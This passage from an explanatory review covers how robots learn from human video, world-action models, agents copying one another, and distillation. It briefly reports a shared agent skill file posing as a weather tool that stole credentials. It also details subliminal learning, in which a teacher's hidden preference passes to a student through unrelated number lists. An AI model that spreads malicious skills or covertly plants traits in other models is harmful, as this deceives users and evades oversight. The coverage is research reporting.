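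These methods should reduce interference from lighting, texture and, in GeoLAM's case, head movement, which is likely the main nuisance in egocentric video. But they have no obvious way to distinguish movement caused by the person from movement caused by the wind. The teacher gives extra weight to regions that move, and a curtain in a breeze moves in three dimensions just as an arm does. Optical flow and changes in depth also pick up both kinds of movement.

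### Predicting what an action will do

A decoder that turns a frame and a code into the next frame is a simple *world model*, a model that predicts how a scene will develop, often given an action. A world model that takes actions as input estimates p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), the probability of the next state given the current state and action. A model trained on video without actions learns what usually happens next, but a robot choosing between two grasps needs to predict the result of each.

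*DreamDojo* uses latent actions in place of the missing action a_t. The researchers, mostly at NVIDIA, assembled 44,711 hours of first-person video, nearly all of it crowdsourced, and labelled it with latent actions, each a code of 32 numbers. They then trained an existing video generator to predict the coming frames from the current frame and the codes. To adapt the model to a particular robot, they replaced the layer that takes in the codes and trained the whole network further on that robot's real commands, so the finished model doesn't use the codes.

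Learning latent actions seems to have been worthwhile, though the measured effect is small. On test scenes modelled on a public dataset of hand manipulation, training on human video without any action input gave no gain in image accuracy over using no human video (19.92 against 19.95 decibels). Adding latent actions raised accuracy to 20.34 decibels, which is about 9% less squared error. Using hand poses measured with a headset instead gave 20.47, so latent actions achieved three quarters of the gain from real measurements.

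A world model of this kind can rank policies before anyone runs them on a robot. Gao and colleagues tested several versions of a fruit-packing policy in 20 real scenes and in DreamDojo's simulation of the same scenes. The real and simulated success rates correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.995), but the simulated rates were often higher because the model is poor at generating subtle failures. The simulation is therefore more reliable for comparing policies than for estimating how often a policy will succeed on a real robot.

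The model can also be used for planning. In another test, five versions of the policy each proposed a movement, DreamDojo predicted the video that would follow each one, and a separate network picked the video that looked closest to finishing the current step. For the more varied of two groups of policies, this improved the success rate by 17% over the best single policy and nearly doubled the rate from picking proposals at random.

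A system can plan without predicting pixels. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, predicts future states as abstract features, which saves computation and lets the model leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact folds of the curtain. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* that, after further training on 62 hours of robot data, V-JEPA 2 could plan manipulation tasks it had not trained on. This type of planner starts with a goal, such as an image of the egg in the carton. It tries out candidate commands in the model, keeps those whose predicted result is closest to the goal, and repeats the search as the robot moves. The search takes time at every step, which Ye and colleagues consider an obstacle to fast control.

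### One network for video and action

A *world-action model* avoids the search by training one network to predict future video and the robot's actions together. The system that Ye and colleagues built, DreamZero, rests on a factorisation:

p(video, actions | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) × p(actions | past, video).

DreamZero starts from a video generator with 14 billion weights and learns to predict video and actions together. To predict actions, it acts as an inverse dynamics model, inferring them from the frames it has just generated. It begins with noise in place of the next 1.6 seconds of video and the next 48 actions, and removes the noise from both together. After the robot has moved, real camera frames replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, so errors in the predicted video don't accumulate. The first version needed 5.7 seconds to compute 1.6 seconds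 of movement. Many optimisations reduced this to 0.15 seconds on two of NVIDIA's data-centre chips.

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of varied robot recordings and tested it in new places with new objects. On kinds of task that occurred in the training data, it completed 62.2% of the steps on average, against 27.4% for the best vision-language-action model trained further on the same data. On tasks absent from its training data, such as untying shoelaces, it completed 39.5%, against 16.3%. These averages include partly finished tasks. On a second robot, the researchers also counted complete successes on new tasks. DreamZero made 49% progress on these but finished the whole task only 22.5% of the time, compared with 7.5% and 12.5% for the two other models.

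DreamZero is trained to predict both video and actions, so it can learn from recordings without action labels by training on video prediction alone. Twelve minutes of video of people performing nine of the new tasks raised progress on them from 38.3% to 54.3%, and 20 minutes of video of a different robot raised it to 55.4%. The standard errors are 7.6 points for the first figure and about 10 for the others, so neither gain is certain. Most of DreamZero's failures began with a wrong video prediction, which the arm then followed, so a person watching the prediction could often have seen the mistake coming.

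Predicting every pixel may be an inefficient way to work out a movement. Collins, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *FLOMO*, argue that videos with different lighting and textures can imply the same action, so they train a video generator to predict the three-dimensional movement of points in the scene instead of pixels. On three tasks outside the robot training data, their model succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts. Two other versions, one predicting video instead of motion and one predicting both, each succeeded in 2. DreamZero, retrained on the same data, succeeded in 6.

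The comparison is fairly clean because the versions were matched, but the result may not hold for larger models. Collins and colleagues used a generator with 5 billion weights and about 14 hours of robot recordings. In one test by Ye and colleagues, DreamZero reached 50% progress with 14 billion weights but only 21% with 5 billion, because the smaller model's predicted video showed things that weren't there. Video prediction may need a larger network to be useful.

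### Finding out what a code means

An engineer who wants to know why a policy with latent actions moved left can read the code it produced, which might be entry 5 of a codebook or 32 decimal numbers. Nobody decided what entry 5 means, so its meaning isn't documented, and another training run could give the same meaning to entry 2.

Minimizing the loss doesn't guarantee that the code describes only the change between frames. Zhang and colleagues point out that, in the linear model, the code z can also contain part of the first frame. The decoder then adds that much less of the first frame from its own input, and the rebuilt image is the same. One code can then stand for different movements in different scenes. Training on altered copies of the frames can remove this ambiguity, but researchers must first recognize that it exists.

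So researchers find out what the codes mean by experiment. Gao and colleagues searched several datasets for the pairs of frames with the most similar codes, and found people and robots performing the same action in very different surroundings. This is a good way to guess what a code means, but a few well-matched examples can't show how often the match fails. Xie and colleagues fitted probes to predict recorded robot controls from GeoLAM's codes. On all four datasets, these probes made smaller errors than probes fitted to any of the other codes they compared. This shows that GeoLAM's codes contain information about the movement, but not what else they contain.

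The test with the two robot arms comes closer to an answer because it changes one thing and measures the effect. LAPA's codes could do well on a probe for movement and still fail this test, since a code can contain information about both the movement and the arm's appearance. Researchers could test the effect of the curtain in the same way, by recording one reach with the curtain tied back, adding a moving curtain to the video afterwards, and comparing the codes for the two versions. If the codes differ, they could then give both to the translator and see whether the robot's command changes too.

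## How well do robots perform after learning from human video?

Adding human video to a robot's training usually helps, most clearly when the robot has to work in a room or with objects that its own recordings don't cover. In nearly every experiment, though, the robot also learned from recordings of robots, sometimes thousands of hours of them. Some studies count successes on real robots, some count them in simulation, and others report only the *validation loss*, the error a network makes when it predicts the actions in recordings kept out of its training. A low validation loss doesn't guarantee that the robot can finish a task, because small errors can compound once it acts on its own predictions.

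### A few hours of video for each task

Kareer and colleagues added human video of four tasks, including egg sorting, to the training of π0.5, a model that Physical Intelligence built between π0 and π0.7. People wearing cameras on their heads and wrists repeated the egg task for five hours and each of the others for three. Software reconstructed the paths of their hands but did not estimate how far each hand had closed, which is hard to judge while the hand is holding something. The robot therefore learned when to open and close its gripper from robot recordings alone. The final training data was half human video and half robot recordings of the most similar task.

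| What only the human video showed | Measure | Without human video | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new kitchen, with spice bottles to put on a rack | Runs completed | 32% | 71% |
| A new bedroom, with jewellery to put away | Runs completed | 25% | 50% |
| New objects on a table to be cleared | Task score | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | Sorting accuracy | 57% | 78% |

Each experiment had only 20 to 40 runs, so the 25-point gain in the bedroom has a standard error of roughly 10 to 15 points and is less certain than it looks. The four gains together are stronger evidence than any one of them.

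The gains depended on what the robot had learned beforehand. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiments with models pretrained on none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the variety of tasks and scenes in their robot data. Human video did not help with none or a quarter of that variety, but it helped considerably with three quarters or more, and adding recordings from other kinds of robots increased the benefit further. More variety presumably also meant more recordings, so the experiment may not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. In the egg task, more robot pretraining kept making human video more useful, even though it soon stopped improving the policy trained without human video. That plateau is unsurprising because no robot recording showed sorting.

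Human video was almost as good as a comparable amount of data from the robot itself on the egg and bedroom tasks, but much worse on clearing the table. On the table task, Kareer and colleagues also tried 400 demonstrations by a different model of robot arm. These helped about as much as human video did, so a policy may learn about as well from a person as from a different model of robot.

### What the converging points can show

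Kareer and colleagues think varied pretraining helps because the network comes to represent people and robots in the same way. Their evidence is a plot of how the trained policies responded to observations from human and robot recordings. For each observation, they averaged 200 of the output vectors (lists of numbers) into one, then used a method called t-SNE to plot the averages as dots in two dimensions.

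t-SNE works out which lists are close neighbours and arranges the dots so that neighbours stay together as far as possible. Without robot pretraining, the human and robot dots formed separate clouds. With more varied pretraining, the clouds increasingly overlapped, even though all the policies had then trained on the same human and robot data. This is what one would expect if the network had learned to represent "an egg going into a carton" without regard to whether a hand or a gripper was holding the egg.

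However, the plot flattens thousands of dimensions into two, which loses most of the information about distance, and its appearance can change with the method's settings. A linear probe on the original numbers might still distinguish people from robots almost perfectly. Averaging 200 vectors also removes details that the policy may need to choose a movement.

The plot also doesn't show that the overlap caused the better performance. Varied pretraining increased both, so the overlap could be a by-product. A more direct test would be to push the human and robot representations apart in an otherwise similar network and see whether human video still helped.

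### Twenty thousand hours and a robot with fingers

Those experiments used few hours of data by the standards of video datasets. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of first-person video, with reconstructed wrist paths and finger movements as the actions. The robot had two hands with 22 joints each. Its five test tasks included separating one card from a deck, picking up fruit with tongs and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe.

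To measure the effect of scale, the researchers trained separate models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video. They then trained each model on robot demonstrations of the test tasks, using 100 per task except for rolling up a shirt, which had 20. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000.

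The validation loss on human video fell along an almost perfectly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the hours:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D.

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the loss would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The loss then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the data lowers it by about 0.002. The formula would still put the loss at zero at about 3 million hours, so the actual loss must flatten out before that.

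Models with a lower loss also performed better on the robot. If this holds elsewhere, engineers can compare collections of human video without running robot tests for each one. However, the evidence comes from five models from one laboratory.

Zheng and colleagues then added a middle stage of training, in which people and the robot performed the same 344 kinds of tabletop task in front of matching cameras. This stage used about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. Afterwards the model could learn a new task from 100 human demonstrations and one robot demonstration. For unscrewing bottle caps, it was given one such set of demonstrations per bottle. It scored 0.88 on folding a shirt and 0.55 on the bottles. Models trained without the large-scale video failed, as did those trained without the middle stage.

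### Equal hours of human and robot data

The results above don't show whether an hour of human video is as useful for training as an hour of robot data. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining the same world-action model on up to 5,000 hours of either human video or robot data, then training each version on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks. On those 15 tasks, validation losses at 5,000 hours were similar (0.0067 after human video and 0.0071 after robot data). On 25 tasks outside the demonstrations, the loss was about 20% lower after human video (0.0204) than after robot data (0.0254). More robot data made almost no difference to the loss on these new tasks.

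The paper also reports tests on a real robot. After pretraining on human video, the robot succeeded in 92.5% of attempts with familiar objects and 90% with new ones, compared with 40% and 0% for a model that had not been pretrained on human or robot recordings. The test therefore shows only that pretraining on human video works better than using neither kind of recording. The abstract presents these gains as if they came from the comparison of human and robot recordings at equal hours.

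Much the same group extended the equal-hours comparison to task success in simulation. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, gave every policy 50 demonstrations of each of 50 simulated tasks and then tested it 50 times on each. The demonstrations all had the same plain background. With 5,000 hours of pretraining, success was:

| Test conditions | Human video | Robot data |
|---|---|---|
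| New backgrounds and table surfaces | 52.3% | 45.6% |
| The same, plus clutter, new lighting and small changes in table height | 27.6% | 22.4% |

Even 1,000 hours of human video did better than 5,000 hours of robot data. With only 100 hours of each, robot data did slightly better under both conditions. For each kind of test, the researchers report the best of several saved versions of a policy, so all of these figures are probably somewhat too high.

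*HumanScale* compared equal hours of human video and robot data, so its results don't show that a human movement teaches a robot as much as a robot movement does. In 100 hours, the human video contained about 45,000 recorded movements and the robot data about 8,000, because operators steer robots slowly and with long pauses. The researchers also selected the human video for its variety, and they kept the test tasks out of the robot data, whereas everyday video probably shows plenty of people picking up cups and sorting fruit. Someone deciding which data to collect can reasonably count all these differences in favour of human video, since speed and variety are what make it attractive.

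The variety of tasks seems to matter separately from the number of hours. *Open-HumanWAM* compared two series of datasets. One grew from 62 tasks at 100 hours to 2,288 tasks at 5,000 hours, while the other covered all 2,288 tasks at every size. Success rose more steeply in the first series, and the paper concludes that variety should grow along with the hours. But both series end with the same 5,000 hours, so the first rose more steeply mostly because it had lower success at 100 hours. An engineer with only 100 hours of video should probably cover as many tasks as possible.

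Human video helped more in unfamiliar conditions than in those that the robot's own demonstrations covered. In one version of the model, the success rate against the familiar background rose from 69.5% without human video to 80.0% with 10,000 hours. In a stronger version, it stayed close to 88% with or without 50,000 hours of human video. Against new backgrounds, the stronger version's success rate rose from 29.2% without human video to 49.1% with 100 hours and 73.2% with 50,000.

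In a smaller test on a real two-armed robot, human video helped in familiar conditions and, again, helped more in unfamiliar ones. The test covered four tasks, including towel folding and tidying a desk, with 50 robot demonstrations of each. Under familiar conditions, pretraining on human video raised success from 57.5% to 87.5%. When the researchers changed the tablecloth, the lighting or both, it raised success from 1 in 40 attempts to 27 in 40. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the test again compared pretraining on human video with no such pretraining, rather than with pretraining on robot data.

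### A million hours and a 12% lower loss

Dyna Robotics says it pretrained its world-action model, DYNA-2, on more than a million hours of first-person video. According to topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the company then trained versions of the model further on robot data and tested them on 14 tasks. By the company's own figures, the overall score rose from 20% with 1,000 hours of video to 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million.

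The company reports that the loss on unseen human video follows the fitted curve 0.0691 × D^−0.0184, where D is the amount of data. A thousandfold increase in data therefore multiplies the loss by 1000^−0.0184, or about 0.88. The loss fell by only about 12%, while the task score more than doubled.

One likely reason is that much of the loss can't be removed. If two eggs are within reach, a person may pick up either, and no network can reliably predict which. Suppose the loss starts at 100 and 80 of that comes from such choices. A fall to 88 then cuts the part that training can reduce from 20 to 8, or by 60%.

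Long tasks also magnify small improvements. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds 85% of the time, the robot finishes the whole task about 20% of the time. At 94% per step, it finishes about 54% of the time. The loss and the task score also measure different things, since the model is scored after further training on robot data. For the loss on robot recordings that the model had not trained on, the company reports an exponent of −0.0713. That corresponds to a 39% reduction, which is more consistent with the improvement on tasks.

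The gains behind the task average were very uneven. Turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours of video, then jumped to 90% at a million. If the lockbox is one of the 14 tasks and all count equally, it accounts for about 6 of the 8 points gained in that last step. The other tasks would then have improved by less than 2 points on average from ten times as much video. Progress looks less steady than the four averages suggest, which makes the benefit of a further tenfold increase hard to predict.

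### When human video adds little

A Toyota Research Institute study, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026), found much smaller benefits from one way of using human video. The researchers trained 89 policies and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real runs. They had 523 hours of data from the robots they wanted to control and 2,271 hours of human video. From the video they produced latent actions and written descriptions of the movements, and tested each separately.

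Training on latent actions and robot actions together brought no improvement. Training on latent actions first helped with new tasks, but the benefit disappeared when both of the policies being compared also trained on 1,150 hours of data from other robots. Latent actions were mainly useful when robot data was scarce. The written descriptions helped more consistently, improving performance on new tasks, under changed lighting and textures, and in following instructions. No use of human video made a statistically significant difference to performance on familiar tasks in familiar conditions.

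This is consistent with the more favourable results, because Kareer and colleagues, *EgoScale* and *HumanScale* all used reconstructed hand movements, which Lin and colleagues did not test. *Open-HumanWAM* suggests that these movements are important. It trained two models on the same 1,000 hours of human video. One learned only to predict future frames, while the other also learned to predict the hand movements in about half of the footage. After equal amounts of pretraining and the same robot demonstrations, the frames-only model succeeded 13.0% of the time against new backgrounds, compared with 34.8% for the model that also learned hand movements. Much of the value of human video therefore seems to depend on how well software can recover the movements in it.

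Differences between the cameras used for human video and those on robots can also undo some of the benefit. Most egocentric video comes from a single head-mounted camera, but many robots also have cameras on their wrists. In one version of the *Open-HumanWAM* model, adding the wrist cameras only when training on robot data lowered the success rate against new backgrounds from 46.1% to about 34%. The stronger version lost only 2.5 percentage points when it used the wrist cameras purely as extra input.

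Performance is much lower when the robot has no demonstrations of the task. The same group trained a larger model on 14,618 hours of robot data and tested it on 20 such tasks in the real world, giving it an image of the desired result. It succeeded 20.0% of the time. Adding 45,938 hours of human video to the training data raised the success rate to 30.5%.

### What the robot data still has to supply

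The phrase "learning from human video" covers very different amounts of robot data:

| Result | Human data | Robot data |
|---|---|---|
| Kareer and colleagues, four tasks | 3–5 hours per task | Large, varied pretraining set, plus recordings of similar tasks |
| Zheng and colleagues, five tasks | 1,000–20,000 hours | 100 demonstrations per task (20 for the shirt) |
| Zheng and colleagues, learning from one robot demonstration | 20,854 hours, about 50 hours of matched tasks, and 100 demonstrations per task or bottle | About 4 hours, plus one demonstration per task or bottle |
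| *HumanScale*, validation loss | Up to 5,000 hours | 1,500 demonstrations |
| *Open-HumanWAM*, simulation | Up to 50,000 hours | 2,500 simulated demonstrations |
| *Open-HumanWAM*, four real tasks | 50,000 hours | 50 demonstrations per task |
| *Open-HumanWAM*, 20 real tasks without demonstrations | 45,938 hours | 14,618 hours |
| Lin and colleagues | 2,271 hours | 523 hours, plus 1,150 from other robots in some versions |
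| DYNA-2, task scores | 1,000 to a million hours | Further training on robot data |

Human video can greatly reduce the number of robot demonstrations needed for a new task. In *Open-HumanWAM*, a model trained on 5,000 hours of human video and 5 robot demonstrations per task did better against new backgrounds than a model trained on 50 demonstrations and no human video. But the robot still has to learn how its own body responds to commands, which video of people doesn't show.

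Force and touch are the other large omission from human video. When Zheng and colleagues pretrained a model on wrist movements alone, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Including the finger joints gave the most consistent results of the three versions they tried, but even perfect finger positions don't determine how much force the hand applies.

Robot demonstrations contain some of the information about force that human video lacks. If an operator commands a robot's finger to a point slightly inside an eggshell, the shell stops the finger, but the motor keeps pushing. The recorded command therefore reflects how hard the robot pressed, even without a touch sensor. A policy can learn from such recordings which commands hold an egg without breaking it. So if a robot trained mostly on human video starts crushing eggs, its few hours of robot demonstrations are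 probably the first place to look for the cause.

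## What passes from one agent to another when it copies?

Robots and software agents can also learn from one another, and what the learner receives depends on the method. A robot that trains on recordings from other robots receives motor commands, an agent that copies another by watching it sees a route, agents that exchange written instructions receive a text file, and a model that trains on another model's outputs receives a long list of probabilities. A person can read some of these much more easily than others.

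### Commands from a different robot

*Cross-embodiment training* means training one policy on recordings from several kinds of robot. In 2023, many laboratories pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot in a collection called Open X-Embodiment, which helped make this approach common. A policy trained on the collection often did better than the policies that individual laboratories had developed for their own robots, at least where those laboratories had little data.

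Developers now mostly use such mixtures for the first stage of training, before they adapt the policy to one robot or task. Robots differ in their number of joints, so Black and colleagues represented every action in π0's training data with as many numbers as their largest robot needs, and filled the unused places with zeros.

These recordings contain real commands, but the same command has different effects on different arms. Turning the elbow by 10 degrees moves the gripper about 5 cm if the forearm is 30 cm long, and about 10 cm if it is 60 cm long. The network has to infer from the images and joint angles which robot it is controlling. Probably only the part of the skill that doesn't depend on the arm carries over, such as where to grip an egg. That would fit the table-clearing experiment by Kareer and colleagues, in which demonstrations by a different model of arm also helped.

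### Following a guide that disappears

An agent can also copy without changing its weights, by watching another agent and remembering what it did. A DeepMind team trained agents to do this in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). The agents move around GoalCycle3D, a simulated landscape with bumpy ground, obstacles and coloured spheres. An agent gains a point for each sphere it enters in the right order and loses a point for a wrong one. The order is a repeating cycle, chosen at random for each task, and following it in reverse earns just as much. With five spheres, two of the 24 possible cycles are correct, so a random guess is right one time in 12.

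A scripted expert that has the correct order moves through the same landscape. The agent learns by reinforcement learning and gets no reward for copying, only for entering spheres. If the expert were always present, following it around would be enough. The researchers therefore hid the expert for parts of each training episode, so that the agent earned more if it remembered the route. They measured the result with

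CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E.

E is the expert's score. The other terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, and present for the first half only. Suppose the expert scores 20 and the agent scores 0 alone. An agent that can only follow scores 20 with the expert present throughout and 10 with the expert present for the first half, which gives 0.75. An agent that also remembers what the expert did scores 20 in both conditions, which gives 1. An agent that doesn't need the expert scores the same in all three conditions, which gives 0.

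In small, flat landscapes, the agent went through all three stages during training. It learned to follow, then to remember, and finally to find the order by trial and error, when it stopped relying on the expert. The researchers made the tasks harder as the agent improved so that copying remained worthwhile. The final agent reached 0.85 in test landscapes with four spheres and no obstacles, where the expert replayed a route recorded from a person. Because that person was a member of the team, the result doesn't show how well the agent would copy people in general.

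Agents trained without a memory, without an expert, or without an extra training signal for tracking the expert's position did not learn the task. Agents learned faster when the expert was always present during training, but those agents couldn't continue the route alone.

Since both directions earn the same, the researchers could check whether the agent had copied the expert's route or merely did better with the expert present. They borrowed this test from studies of animal imitation. Across 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown, whereas chance would have produced a match about half the time.

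The agent copied mistakes just as readily. When the expert showed a wrong order and then disappeared, the agent kept repeating it. It had trained only with near-perfect experts, so training gave it no reason to stop following one. The researchers also don't know whether the agent remembers the order of the spheres or a path over the ground. They suggest testing this by moving the spheres when the expert disappears. A linear probe found units in the agent's memory that signalled whether the expert was present, but this doesn't show how the agent stores the route.

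### Copying a choice and copying a value

The GoalCycle3D agent learned its own way of copying. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) instead compares two hand-written copying rules in simulations. A learner searches a grid of 100 squares with walls and four reward sites, worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after making move a in square s. The learner spends ten episodes with an expert, then ten alone.

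One rule, *decision biasing*, acts on the learner's choices. It mixes the learner's own move probabilities with a policy that always heads towards the expert:

π = (1 − ω) π_own + ω π_social.

The other, *value shaping*, acts on the estimates. Whenever the expert makes a move, the learner adds a bonus κ to its own estimate for that move in that square:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + κ.

If the learner would turn left at a junction 20% of the time and the expert has just gone left, decision biasing with ω = 0.5 raises the probability to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. When the expert leaves, the probability returns to what the learner's own experience supports, whereas the bonus from value shaping stays in the learner's value estimates until experience corrects it.

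Learners that used value shaping matched the expert within the first ten episodes and maintained that performance after the expert left. Learners that used decision biasing without an internal map of which move leads where did worse after the expert left than similar learners that had never had one, probably because they had explored little beyond the expert's routes. Decision biasing with an internal map gave the best results after the expert left, because the learner could use the map to plan new routes.

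The learners saw only the expert's movements, not its values or map. Even so, learners with maps of their own ended up with maps closer to the expert's than those of solitary learners. Following the expert took them to the squares that mattered, and they learned the rest from their own experience there. So two agents can have similar internal estimates without one having passed its estimates to the other.

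When Keßler and colleagues swapped two of the rewards, the value bonuses pointed to the wrong places and performance dropped at first, but learners with maps recovered. The researchers did not test whether a copied map would be a handicap if the walls moved.

### Skills written as text

Language-model agents can pass on a procedure by writing it down. Many personal assistants built on OpenClaw, a software framework for agents, keep written procedures called *skill files* that other agents can install. For *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) followed several online communities of such agents for a month. The largest, Moltbook, had 167,963 registered agents, 23,980 posts and 232,813 comments when they collected the data.

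Agents there shared a workflow for testing software and a procedure for turning emails into podcasts, and others suggested improvements. One skill, presented as a weather tool, stole login credentials. Within 24 hours of an agent exposing it, others had built tools for checking skills.

People can read a skill file before installing it, which is a large advantage over a policy's weights, but the weather tool shows that they need to read past the title. It is harder to establish that the agents learned from each other at all. Many organised their memories in the same way, with a long-term file, daily logs and separate skill files, but this is OpenClaw's default. When agents' posts built on one another, they may have been reproducing patterns from human forums in their training data. People could also post while posing as agents. Some accounts were inactive, and most agents never wrote a post,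 since there were about seven registered agents for every post.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, and add that a single person coded the observations and that the team ran its own agents on the platforms. They offer the study as a source of research questions. Researchers could investigate one of these questions with the test from GoalCycle3D, by giving randomly chosen agents one of two equally good workflows and seeing which one the agents' contacts adopt.

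Even then, the route from one agent to the next might be hard to follow, because every agent in these communities is both a source and a receiver. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) call this interactive learning in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*. They warn of two layers of opacity, one inside each model and one in the exchanges between models.

### What a teacher's probabilities add

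*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A common distillation loss compares the two models' probabilities:

L = Σ_t Σ_v p_T(v | x_<t) log [p_T(v | x_<t) / p_S(v | x_<t)].

Here x_<t is the text so far, v runs over the vocabulary, and T and S stand for teacher and student. The loss is zero when the two models' probabilities all match.

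*TIP* (2026) gives an example from a trigonometry problem. The student gave the letter B a probability of 98.2%, then wrote the cotangent formula upside down. The teacher gave 52.4% to A, 11.7% to C and 6.3% to B. With a single correct answer as the target, the student would have learned only to write A. The teacher's probabilities also rank C above B and show that the teacher was far from certain. Most of the loss comes from A, because the student gave it at most about 0.1%. At 0.1%, that term is 0.524 × ln(0.524/0.001), or about 3.3.

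The teacher in this example scored text that the student had written, much as the expert in DAgger labels situations that the learner reaches by itself. Collecting text from the teacher and training the student to imitate it often takes fewer resources. For agents, this text consists of whole task runs. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines a run as a system message, a task description, and a sequence of actions, each followed by the environment's response. Training on these runs is behaviour cloning with a model as the demonstrator.

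One sampled token contains far less information than the teacher's full set of probabilities. Over thousands of samples, though, the token frequencies approach those probabilities, including small biases unrelated to the task.

### A preference for wolves in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, with a later version in 2026, that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to it. They called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed their design:

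1. Give a language model an instruction that it loves wolves and thinks about them all the time.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Train a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about wolves.
5. Put 50 differently worded questions to the student, such as what its favourite animal is, 100 times each, and count the answers that mention wolves.

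The model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards. The second figure depended heavily on two settings.

One is the *rank* in LoRA, a cheap method of further training. LoRA leaves the original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA.

B and A are thin matrices, r is the rank and α sets the size of the correction. For a matrix with a million weights (1,000 by 1,000), a correction of rank 8 has only 16,000 numbers to train. The other setting is the system prompt, a short text that precedes every conversation. Qwen's default prompt tells the model that it is Qwen, a helpful assistant. All the students in this table trained with that prompt:

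| LoRA rank | Wolf answers, tested with the same prompt | Wolf answers, tested with no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% |

Training on numbers can evidently also lower the preference, as it did at rank 2. Rank 8 worked best for cats and rank 64 for eagles, but no rank worked for dolphins. Training all the weights instead of a LoRA correction removed the effect. When both training and testing used a different prompt, which called the model ChatGPT, wolves appeared in 97.9% of answers at rank 8.

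Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA and the training context, and their experiments support this for the open models they tested. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes those models for customers, so outsiders can't check whether the explanation applies there.

### Why the two models need a common starting point

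Subliminal learning works most consistently when teacher and student come from the same model, according to the review of earlier work in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). A theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains why a shared model should help, for one very small training step.

Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start with. Training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ that reduces some loss L, so Δ = −a∇L for a small positive a. Now take any unrelated input. If the matrix J describes how the output for that input changes with the weights, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ. A step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

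δ = η JᵀJΔ,

where η is the size of the step. The effect of this movement on the teacher's loss L is approximately

∇L · δ = −(η/a) ‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be positive. Imitating the teacher on any input at all therefore moves the student towards lower loss on the teacher's task, or leaves that loss unchanged.

Suppose each model has only two weights, and the teacher's moved by (3, −2) in some tiny unit. The output for a list of numbers rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 2 for each unit of the second, so J = (1, 2) and the teacher's output changed by 3 − 4 = −1. With η = 0.1, the student moves by 0.1 × (−1) × (1, 2) = (−0.1, −0.2). Its first weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the dot product of the two movements is still positive, at −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1. The argument would fail for a student with different initial weights, because it would have a different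 J and its output would differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides the trait.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies an experiment that comes closer to the theorem. A teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits. It also has extra outputs that are not trained and change only because they share earlier layers with the digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights and learns to reproduce only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. It then recognises digits much better than chance, without having seen a digit or a label. The experiment doesn't use LoRA, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation of subliminal learning.

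Li and colleagues show that part of the guarantee still holds when the teacher trains for many steps, although its other training examples add terms that can be positive or negative. In their experiments, the shared starting weights were necessary. The condition seems looser for language models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* mentions a report that traits can pass between different models when the questions cover a wide range of subjects.

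The theorem also doesn't quite cover the wolf experiment. An instruction made that teacher prefer wolves, so its weights didn't change and Δ is zero. Something in how the model represents wolves and numbers must connect the two.

### Which numbers carry the preference

A possible connection is *token entanglement*, in which raising the probability of one token also raises that of an unrelated one. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) tested this in reverse, by telling a model that it loves a certain number and then asking for its favourite animal. The number 087 is linked to owls, for example, and 747 to eagles. With the most effective number for each animal, the probability of owls rose 156-fold and that of eagles about 500-fold, but that of cats rose only 1.5-fold. Yet a preference for cats was among those that passed to Nief and colleagues' students. Unless the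 link is much stronger in their model, entanglement can't account for that result. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) likewise found that entanglement contributes to the transfer through number lists but isn't its main cause.

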